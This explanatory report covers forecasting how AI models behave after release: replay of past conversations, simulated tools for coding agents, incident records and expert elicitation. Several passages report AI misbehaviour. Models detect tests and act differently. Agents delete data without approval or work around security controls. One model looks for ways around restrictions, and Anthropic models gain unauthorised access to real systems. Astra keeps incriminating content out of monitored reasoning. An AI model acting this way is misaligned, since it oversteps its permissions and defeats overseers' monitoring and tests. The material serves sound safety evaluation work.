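### Whether a model can tell replay from real use

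A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reweighting the classes of request can't correct for this difference between test and deployment conditions, but replay should reduce it because the requests are real.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to judge whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. They also had monitoring models search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how it would be graded or monitored, or that it had concluded it was in an alignment test, meaning a test for behaviour such as deception. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

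| | Real use | Replay | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
| Reasoning that mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests |

The other tests included well-known coding and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for deception. Their format often revealed that they were tests, for example through exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

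This was a fairly easy case for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had already taken part in, whereas a new model continues text written by its predecessor and might notice the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that later model in September, gives less reassuring results for replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from a mixture of models, so the last figure isn't a clean comparison. Even so, a developer has to measure again for each model how closely replay resembles real use.

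### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools' results.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They replayed GPT-5.5 on work originally done by GPT-5.4. The simulating model had access to:

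- the original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result, including any failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only connections to network services.

To check realism, a judge model compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and chose the one it thought was real. Without the simulation aids, it chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own tasks, its misbehaviour rates were also close to those in the real sessions.

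A result near 50% can mean either that the simulation is realistic or that the judge is weak. OpenAI's later safety reports used a newer judge. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this judge labeled the simulated session as real in 42% of cases, and the figure for Astra was 42.6%. The judge could therefore distinguish simulated sessions from real ones somewhat better than chance.

OpenAI now uses the method routinely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replay predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or working around security controls, than for GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the model's internal use then showed increases of similar size. This success is useful because the forecast was unfavourable to the product.

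Replaying 54,218 tasks produced 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% reduction. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the reduction, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. The reduction was then 57%. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same report found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the improvement might therefore reflect a change in what the monitor can detect.

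The original session is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A more capable agent is more likely to diverge, so the simulation may be least accurate for the releases that change the most. OpenAI also describes these results as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users give the agent different work.

### Public conversations as a substitute

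Outside researchers can replay public conversations, but not private ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. The resulting dataset, WildChat, contains 1 million of them.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat dataset through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

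This is also an unplanned test of deployment shift. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from people who had agreed to make them public, yet using them raised the average error by a factor of only about 1.4. For ordinary chat, the frequency of many kinds of misbehaviour seems to depend more on the model than on the exact mix of conversations.

The result doesn't extend to work with tools. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. It puts the difference at about 37-fold, which is hard to reconcile with its average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misaligned behaviours unless a few extreme cases dominate the 37-fold figure. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy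 than its size. WildChat contains few tasks that involve tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge some kinds of deception. Sheahan and Carroll found that without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error increased most, to about three times as large, for forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty.

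WildChat may be more useful for ranking models than for forecasting rates of misaligned behavior. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model to flag apparent misalignment. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment testing tool, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. But WildChat may be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to others because its conversations came from ChatGPT, and nobody outside the other companies can check the rates for those companies' models against real use.

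### New features, missing traffic and rare failures

OpenAI replayed conversations from successive versions of the same chat product, only months apart. The results show how much error comes from assuming that requests stay the same when the product has changed little. Williams and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

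Replaying past conversations can underestimate harm when a new feature launches, as with account actions in the assistant's invented history. If the developer had replayed the spring conversations before the summer launch, and the new model had the failure rates in the first example, the forecast failure rate would have been 1.57%, close to the actual summer rate of 1.66%. But forecast harm would have been 604 units per 10,000 requests, and actual harm 1,501. The spring conversations contained no account actions, which made up only 2% of summer use but caused two-thirds of the harm.

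For classes of request that already exist, the developer can do better by combining replay with a forecast of the usage profile, based on records of past drift. The developer sorts the replayed requests into classes, measures the new model's failure rate in each, and weights these rates by each class's forecast share of usage. A new class still requires purpose-built tests and a separate estimate of how much people will use it.

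Some existing use may also be missing from the records. OpenAI's study of chat releases left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, so its forecasts apply most directly to the remaining traffic. If the assistant's business customers use account actions more than other people do, a replay that excludes them will underestimate the harm even if nobody's behaviour changes after release.

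The method can't yet measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur about once a day on a service with 10 million conversations a day, but a replay of 1 million conversations would have only about a 1 in 10 chance of including it.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where serious failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. For the assistant, account actions would make up a much larger share of the replayed conversations than their 2% share of use. This oversampling wouldn't help with dangerous requests that depend on a tool the old model didn't have.

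## Learning the kinds of shift from incident records

Another company may already have released a feature that a developer can't test by replay. Reports of what went wrong there can reveal conditions that the developer's own tests leave out. Incident records mainly show which kinds of mismatch occur. They seldom show how often, because they list failures without counting the uses in which nothing went wrong.

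A developer can work through them in five steps:

1. Collect incidents from comparable systems, meaning ones with similar users, tools and permissions, and merge reports of the same event.
2. For each incident, write down the test assumption that proved false, such as "users are adults".
3. Group the incidents by failed assumption.
4. Turn each group into a scenario to test, or into a new class if the usage profile has no place for it.
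5. Look for a count of total use over the same period before computing any rate. Without one, treat the groups only as a list of things that can go wrong.

Incident records can include many duplicates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) started its catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents with 602 candidate records, 115 of which were duplicates.

### Coding incidents by failed assumption

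Public databases usually classify incidents by harm or by cause, so the developer has to infer the failed assumption from the description. The table gives the inferred assumption for four incidents. The deleted database incident comes from Kumar and colleagues. The other three come from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children.

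| Incident | Assumption that proved false | What the assistant's developer could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing (2025) | The agent obeys a standing instruction not to act | Account actions requested while such an instruction is in force |
| A chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds (2023) | Users are adults | A separate class for health questions from minors |
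| A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot (2024) | Testers can judge each reply on its own | Conversations that continue for weeks |
| A weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student (2025) | Someone checks the output before anyone acts on it | Account actions that take effect without the user's confirmation |

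Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident the one cause most directly involved. They attributed 779 incidents to how people or organisations deployed and governed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to failures of the model itself and 59 to the handling of private data. A test that only grades a model's answers would have missed the main cause of most of these incidents.

Their coding is provisional. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement on causes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Finer categories are harder to code. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents into 12 failure modes, and settling the definitions took more than sixteen rounds of revision. It notes that reports rarely contain enough consistent detail for anything finer. A developer should have two people code the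 incidents separately and let them answer "unknown".

Engineers' own accounts of failures tend to be more detailed than news articles. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in systems that combine a language model with search, tools and other software. It attributes 11 of them (7.3%) to a shift between users' queries and the documents the system searched. Because this figure is a share of recorded failures, it can't be used to forecast how often such a shift occurs.

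After grouping the incidents, the developer can compare them with an existing test set. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The tests cover only 3 of the 12 parts of a system in which the catalogued failures occurred. They also leave out the 92 catalogued failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A developer who used only InjecAgent would have no test resembling the deleted database. The developer doesn't need to know total use to make this comparison, because one well-documented incident is enough to show that a condition can occur.

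### Who reports, and what triggers a report

The best-known public sources differ in almost everything that affects a count.

| Source | Who reports | What triggers a record | Count of total use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | An alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | None |
| OECD incident monitor | Software that scans the news | An event in which AI led to harm or plausibly could | None |
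| US crash reports for automated driving | Companies named in a federal order | A crash with injury or certain property damage, if the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds | None in the reports, but outside estimates of mileage exist |
| US reports on medical devices | Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report; clinicians and patients may | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | None |
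| US recalls of medical devices | Manufacturers | A recall | Number of authorised devices, but not how often anyone uses them |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Human editors check submissions to the database, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of them. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories and can count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

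Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mandatory reporting fixes some of these problems. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but not to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. This bias is a bigger problem for driver-assistance features in private cars than for driverless fleets.

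The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise states in its *Device Adverse Event Overview* that its reports alone cannot be used to determine how common an event is. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports, though Babic and colleagues caution that their manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting. They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%.

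More fundamentally, the FDA's system has no way to report a shift, because a hospital starting to use a device on a different population is not an adverse event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, and the error is visible only when someone examines the whole group.

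*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices, or 4.8%. The most common type of problem, reported for 12 of the 43, was with how people used the device. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when a device moves to a setting unlike the original one. The category also includes ordinary failures to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so 12 is not a count of deployment shifts.

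### A missing denominator

Suppose a competitor's assistant can already act in users' accounts, and the developer finds ten public reports of it deleting the wrong files. The failure rate is

number of reports ÷ (number of account actions × share of failures that anyone reports).

The table gives the rate per 100,000 account actions under different assumptions.

| Account actions | All failures reported | 10% reported | 1% reported |
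| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The same ten incident reports could come from a failure rate of one in a million or one in a hundred, depending on how many times the system was used. Not knowing the number of uses adds far more uncertainty than chance variation in a count of ten.

Trends have the same weakness, because a count can rise when people use the system more or report more of its failures. Companies reported 537 crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. They had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage, but the rate would still have fallen unless the true figure was about 108 million or lower. They also don't adjust for a change in the reporting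 rules in June 2025, when NHTSA introduced a minimum amount of property damage for less severe crashes and ended most duplicate reporting, which may explain part of the fall.

Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm are much rougher. They estimate that US conversations about self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025, while those in which a chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, implying that the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. The estimate mostly extends OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, and they put a weight of only 59% on the conclusion that use grew while the rate fell.

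Even a developer who knows the total use has to estimate the share of failures that people report. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from the overlap between two lists, but this works only if the lists are roughly independent. Kumar and colleagues warn that they can't use duplicates in their catalogue to estimate how many failures nobody disclosed, because their sources overlap and are not random samples.

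### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior. Two assumptions had failed: that a blocked agent stops, and that a safety check can judge each action separately.

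OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, and that it saw no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates, and it changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the tests contributed.

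Doing well on such tests also doesn't show that the list of scenarios is complete. A developer can backtest the list by building the groups from incidents before a cut-off date and counting how many later incidents fit one of them. If 15 of the next 20 fit, a quarter of the new incidents involved an assumption that nobody had listed. That would be a reason to keep an allowance for unnamed shifts, although they may not account for a quarter of use.

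*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The failed assumption was that the test conditions matched their description. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. It has since added one.

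In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. The failed assumption is the same under both explanations, so a developer who classifies incidents by the assumption that failed can write a test before investigators agree on the cause.

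The case also shows that an incident rate can mislead even when the total number of transcripts is known. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe beyond these four, a rate of one per 120 million. Its first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. The smaller total is closer to the number of times this failure could have happened, though it leaves out the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

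Recreating the conditions was difficult. In a simulated version of one incident, the model originally involved took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

### Unreported failures and new kinds of use

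Before an incident enters a public database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If each of these six stages lost half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would remain.

Incident records miss some kinds of failure more than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that reliance on the media favours surprising or controversial events, almost all of them reported in English. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases also over-represent large companies. These biases can change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

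If the assistant deleted a folder of family photographs, the incident could make the news, but an answer based on last year's dosage advice probably won't, and the user may never learn that it was wrong. A developer who relied on public incidents would write many scenarios for account actions and could miss the conditional shift in health questions. Customer complaints and regular checks of old answers by clinicians would help the developer find that shift.

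New kinds of use have no incidents at first because few people have tried them. Suppose users of the limited preview make 10,000 account actions and report no failures, but would report only 1% of any failures. By the reasoning used earlier for a clean test record, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3%. Official action can take even longer to appear. The median recall in Ren and colleagues' study came 458 days after authorisation, so a search one year after a competitor's launch would miss more than half of such recalls.

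A developer can learn more about unseen failures from a random sample of sessions than from an incident database. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If testers examine 2,000 sessions and see six kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimate is 0.3%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops when it is low enough. The developer may count a failure as new only if no existing fix would address it, which keeps trivial variants from inflating the number of kinds. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected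 for repeated checking.

The method requires sessions drawn at random from the expected use, or from a mix that differs from it in a known way. To cover account actions, the developer would have to include pilot users who already have access to them.

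## Asking experts and combining their estimates with data

Records alone can't show how many people will use a new feature, so for the limited preview of account actions, the developer has to ask people for estimates and turn their answers into an assumed shift.

### Questions that experts can answer

Experts should estimate observable quantities, such as the share of requests that will be account actions three months after release, rather than the radius of a chi-square ball. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* that radii of every kind are hard to interpret.

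Intuition about a radius would also mislead experts. The developer planned for account actions to make up 0.2% of use. If the other classes keep their proportions, the chi-square divergence is 0.001 when account actions reach 0.4% and 0.081 when they reach 2%. The fivefold increase from 0.4% to 2% makes the divergence 81 times as large. Experts should estimate the share, and an analyst can calculate the radius if the guarantee needs one.

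A good question specifies a quantity, a way of measuring it and a date, so that anyone can check the answer. For example, the developer could ask "In the thirteenth week after release, what percentage of all requests will the current classifier label as account actions?" rather than "How popular will account actions be?" The developer could also ask for the share in the busiest week, or for the chance that the average user of the preview makes between two and ten account actions a week.

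Splitting the quantity into parts often helps. If 5% of traffic comes from users with access to the preview, and 8% of their requests are account actions, the overall share is 0.4%. The developer controls who gets access, so the experts can concentrate on estimating the 8%.

The experts shouldn't know that the guarantee fails when the share exceeds about 1%, because that could influence their estimates. The developer can ask them for the chance that the share exceeds each of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, without revealing which figure matters for the release.

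### An elicitation, step by step

Structured expert elicitation means collecting judgements under fixed, documented rules. For the preview, it could go like this:

1. Choose the people. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, which concerns the spread of an oyster parasite, favours a large, diverse group with clearly specified roles, to limit the influence of people's own interests. The developer might invite eight people, including an analyst who worked on an earlier launch, a support agent, a salesperson and an outsider with no stake in the release date.
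2. Prepare the evidence. Everyone receives the same short file, with the record of past drift, the results of earlier launches and the plan for inviting users. The file leaves out the analyst's own forecast, since people tend to stay close to the first number they see.
3. Collect private estimates. Each person gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. In a common four-step version, they also say how sure they are that the range contains the truth. The analyst uses this to convert all the ranges to the same level, such as 90%.
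4. Discuss the differences. A facilitator shows the estimates without names and asks for reasons behind the high and low ones. Suppose the best estimates run from 0.1% to 3%, and the person who wrote 3% thought that the preview would be open to every subscriber. The discussion can correct that misunderstanding.
5. Collect second estimates, again in private. People may change their answers but don't have to agree.
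6. Pool the second estimates into one distribution.

How an analyst pools the experts' estimates affects the upper limit. Suppose one expert gives a median of 0.2% and a 95th percentile of 0.5%, while another gives 1% and 4%. The average of the two 95th percentiles is 2.25%. If the analyst fits a lognormal curve to each expert's answers and averages the probabilities, the 95th percentile is about 2.9%. This second method takes better account of the chance that the more pessimistic expert is right, so it is safer for setting an assumed shift, which depends on the upper tail.

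### Three protocols and their record

The best-known protocols differ mainly in how a group arrives at one answer.

| | Cooke's Classical Model | SHELF | IDEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion | Not required | Yes, led by a facilitator | Yes, between two private estimates |
| How the group reaches one answer | Average weighted by past performance | Agreement on one distribution | Mathematical average |
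| Questions with known answers | Required | Not required | Optional |

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first give private estimates. They then discuss what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all their arguments, and agree on a distribution to represent that view. The six steps above closely follow IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

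Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to people who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes the scoring. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers create four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst calculates

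T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell into a bin and p is the share that should have. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. That probability is the calibration score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

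Small differences in performance can produce very different weights. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions, where a well-calibrated expert would expect two true values to fall outside the 90% range. The first expert has four outside, two at each end, with the rest split evenly around the median, and gets a calibration score of 0.62. The second has eight outside, four at each end, and scores 0.006. The second expert would need an information score about 100 times higher to earn the same weight.

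In the result most favourable to Cooke's method, it scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the score was the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, and that it was calculated on the same questions used to set them. So this result doesn't show how well the weights work on new questions, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

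*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which weighting experts equally did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. It also cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A developer who asked eight experts 20 questions each would have 160 judgements.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. People who helped develop IDEA wrote the second paper. SHELF doesn't score its participants on known answers, so a developer who uses it learns nothing about their accuracy until the forecast date.

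None of this evidence is strong enough to settle the choice. For most developers, a sensible default is the IDEA procedure with equal weights, plus calibration questions to check whether the group's ranges are too narrow. Self-confidence is a poor substitute for those questions, since more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*.

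### Past drift as calibration questions

Records of past drift can provide calibration questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested the experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. The assistant's developer could show experts the usage profile for a past quarter and ask them to estimate the share of health questions two quarters later. As in a backtest, the experts should see only what was known at the time.

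It is harder to find answers that the experts don't already know. People who work on the product may remember its main figures, and experts can easily look up those in published reports. Less familiar breakdowns work better, such as the share of coding requests in one country or among accounts of a certain age.

The questions should also cover different products and periods. The invented drift record contains eight quarterly changes in each of five classes, which makes 40 possible questions. But the shares in a quarter must add up to 100%, and a single event can move several at once. An expert surprised by one such event may miss several answers and look badly calibrated because of one mistake.

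In three social-science studies with related questions, Calleo found that 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent questions.

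### Automated forecasters

AI systems can now take part in such exercises. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. ForecastBench results from July 2026, on another set of general questions, suggested that AI models had probably become as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

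Neither comparison was designed to measure skill at forecasting deployment shift. General questions often come with news reports, betting odds or a long public history, while a forecast of account actions depends on a company's private records and launch plans. Before relying on professionals or bots, a developer should look for a test of how well they forecast deployment shift, or run one with its own calibration questions. Questions for a bot must use unpublished figures, since it may have seen published ones in training or be able to look them up.

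Wilson's results also suggest that adding forecasters indiscriminately can make a team less accurate. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. Weighting forecasters by performance may help. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were good, but performance weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

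### From estimates to a probability

Suppose the pooled estimate of account actions' share of use has a median of 0.4% and a 95th percentile of 2%. The developer wants to know the chance that the share stays below 1%, because with only six tests of account actions, the guarantee holds only up to about that level.

A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice because the share can't be negative and could turn out several times larger than expected. The logarithm of the share then follows a bell curve, whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median:

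1. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(2/0.4)/1.645, or about 0.98.
2. The 1% limit is ln(1/0.4)/0.98, or about 0.94 standard deviations above the median.
3. The chance of a value below that point is about 83%.

The experts' estimates imply a 17% chance that use will fall outside the conditions the guarantee covers. This is not the same as a 17% chance of more than 5 serious failures per 1,000 requests, because the assistant might handle account actions very well even though six tests would be too few to show it.

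The chance depends less on the shape of the curve than on the limit. A Weibull curve, another common choice, gives 80% with the same median and 95th percentile. The lognormal curve gives 89% with the more exact limit of 1.3%. If the developer reserves 0.2% of use for unknown types of request, as suggested earlier, the limit falls to 0.6% and the chance to 66%.

### Formulas for an uncertainty set

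Other guarantees need an uncertainty set, which contains all the changes that a model should withstand. Two recent methods build this set from experts' judgements about individual features. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) does so for logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its motivating example is a survey used to predict who is at risk of homelessness, where new wording can change people's answers even if their circumstances stay the same.

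For a numerical feature, an expert gives the probability c that a recorded value will shift by no more than u in either direction. The method assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and becomes steadily less likely further out. The probability c fixes its spread:

b = −u / ln(1 − c).

Each unit of shift then has a cost of

w = 1/b = −ln(1 − c) / u.

If an expert is 80% sure that a reported age will shift by no more than two years, each year of shift costs about 0.8. For a feature with K categories, c is the probability that a record stays in its category, and any change costs

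w = ln(c(K − 1) / (1 − c)).

The uncertainty set contains every combination of changes whose average penalty per record is at most −ln θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The penalty formulas come from a likelihood test. A set of changes to N records passes the test if it is at least θ^N times as likely as no change at all.

Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, developed the earlier version for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests. For features that take whole-number values, c is the probability that a value doesn't change. The size of any change follows a geometric distribution, and each step costs

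w = ln(1 / (1 − c)).

A step adds 2.3 to the total when c is 0.9 and 0.92 when c is 0.6, so the set allows larger changes in the features that experts consider less stable. The total over N records is at most −N ln θ, the same limit per record as in the later method.

Both papers justify their distributions by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the least information beyond what is known. The principle yields the Laplace and geometric distributions when the average size of a shift is known, but not when only the probability of staying in a range is known, so choosing these distributions is a further assumption.

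A larger problem is that the experts' probabilities mainly determine the relative cost of each change, while θ largely determines the size of the set. Suppose the class of request is a categorical feature with five values, and experts think a request has a 95% chance of staying in its class. The cost of changing class is then 4.33, and the set allows 2.4% of requests to change class when θ is 0.9 and 16% when θ is 0.5. With θ at 0.9, lowering the experts' probability from 95% to 90% raises the share only from 2.4% to 2.9%.

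Justin and colleagues suggest choosing θ by cross-validation, among other methods, but cross-validation on the training data can't show how large a future shift will be.

Both papers tested what happens when experts misjudge the probabilities. They created 5,000 altered test sets for each combination of dataset and settings, then repeated this with probabilities up to 0.2 away from those the model had assumed. The robust decision trees improved on ordinary trees by about as much when the assumed probabilities were wrong as when they were right. The best results came with θ between 0.75 and 0.9, where robust trees lost an average of 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy if no shift occurred. Sun and colleagues also found that their models kept performing well when the probabilities were wrong. However, the altered data came from the same families of distributions that the methods assume, so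 the tests don't show how the methods would handle an unexpected kind of shift.

The developer can't use the 83% as c in these formulas, because it describes uncertainty about one overall share, whereas c describes how often individual records change. Setting c to 0.83 would mean that 17% of requests change class. For the assistant, putting the forecast share directly into the ratio-of-shares bound is simpler.

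### Combining sources without double counting

Counting the same evidence twice makes a forecast look more certain than the evidence justifies. Suppose the experts base their estimate on the drift record, and an analyst then gets the same median and range from that record. If the analyst combines the two estimates as if they were independent, the median stays at 0.4%, but the standard deviation of the logarithm falls from 0.98 to 0.69. The chance of staying below 1% then appears to rise from 83% to 91%.

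The developer can avoid this in two ways. It can show the experts all the evidence and treat their second estimates as the combined forecast, or it can withhold one source, such as the results of a customer survey, and have an analyst combine that source with their estimates afterwards. The developer should choose before the exercise starts and record what each person saw. In the running example, the experts' 95th percentile of 2% matches the share that account actions reached in the earlier launch. If the experts knew about that launch, the analyst shouldn't add it again.

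Experts can also base their estimates on the same evidence. If ten colleagues have read the same launch plan and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as that of 1.8 independent experts. In general, n experts whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. An outsider with different information may therefore improve the average more than several additional colleagues would.

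Double counting is less likely when each source supplies a different part of the calculation, as in the earlier combination of replayed failure rates and forecast shares. For the preview, the experts would supply only the share of account actions. Once the preview has its first users, the developer can use their requests to update the forecast.

### Choosing a value when errors have different costs

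The developer still has to choose one value from the forecast distribution, weighing the harm of a broken guarantee against the drawbacks of a weaker claim, extra tests or a delay.

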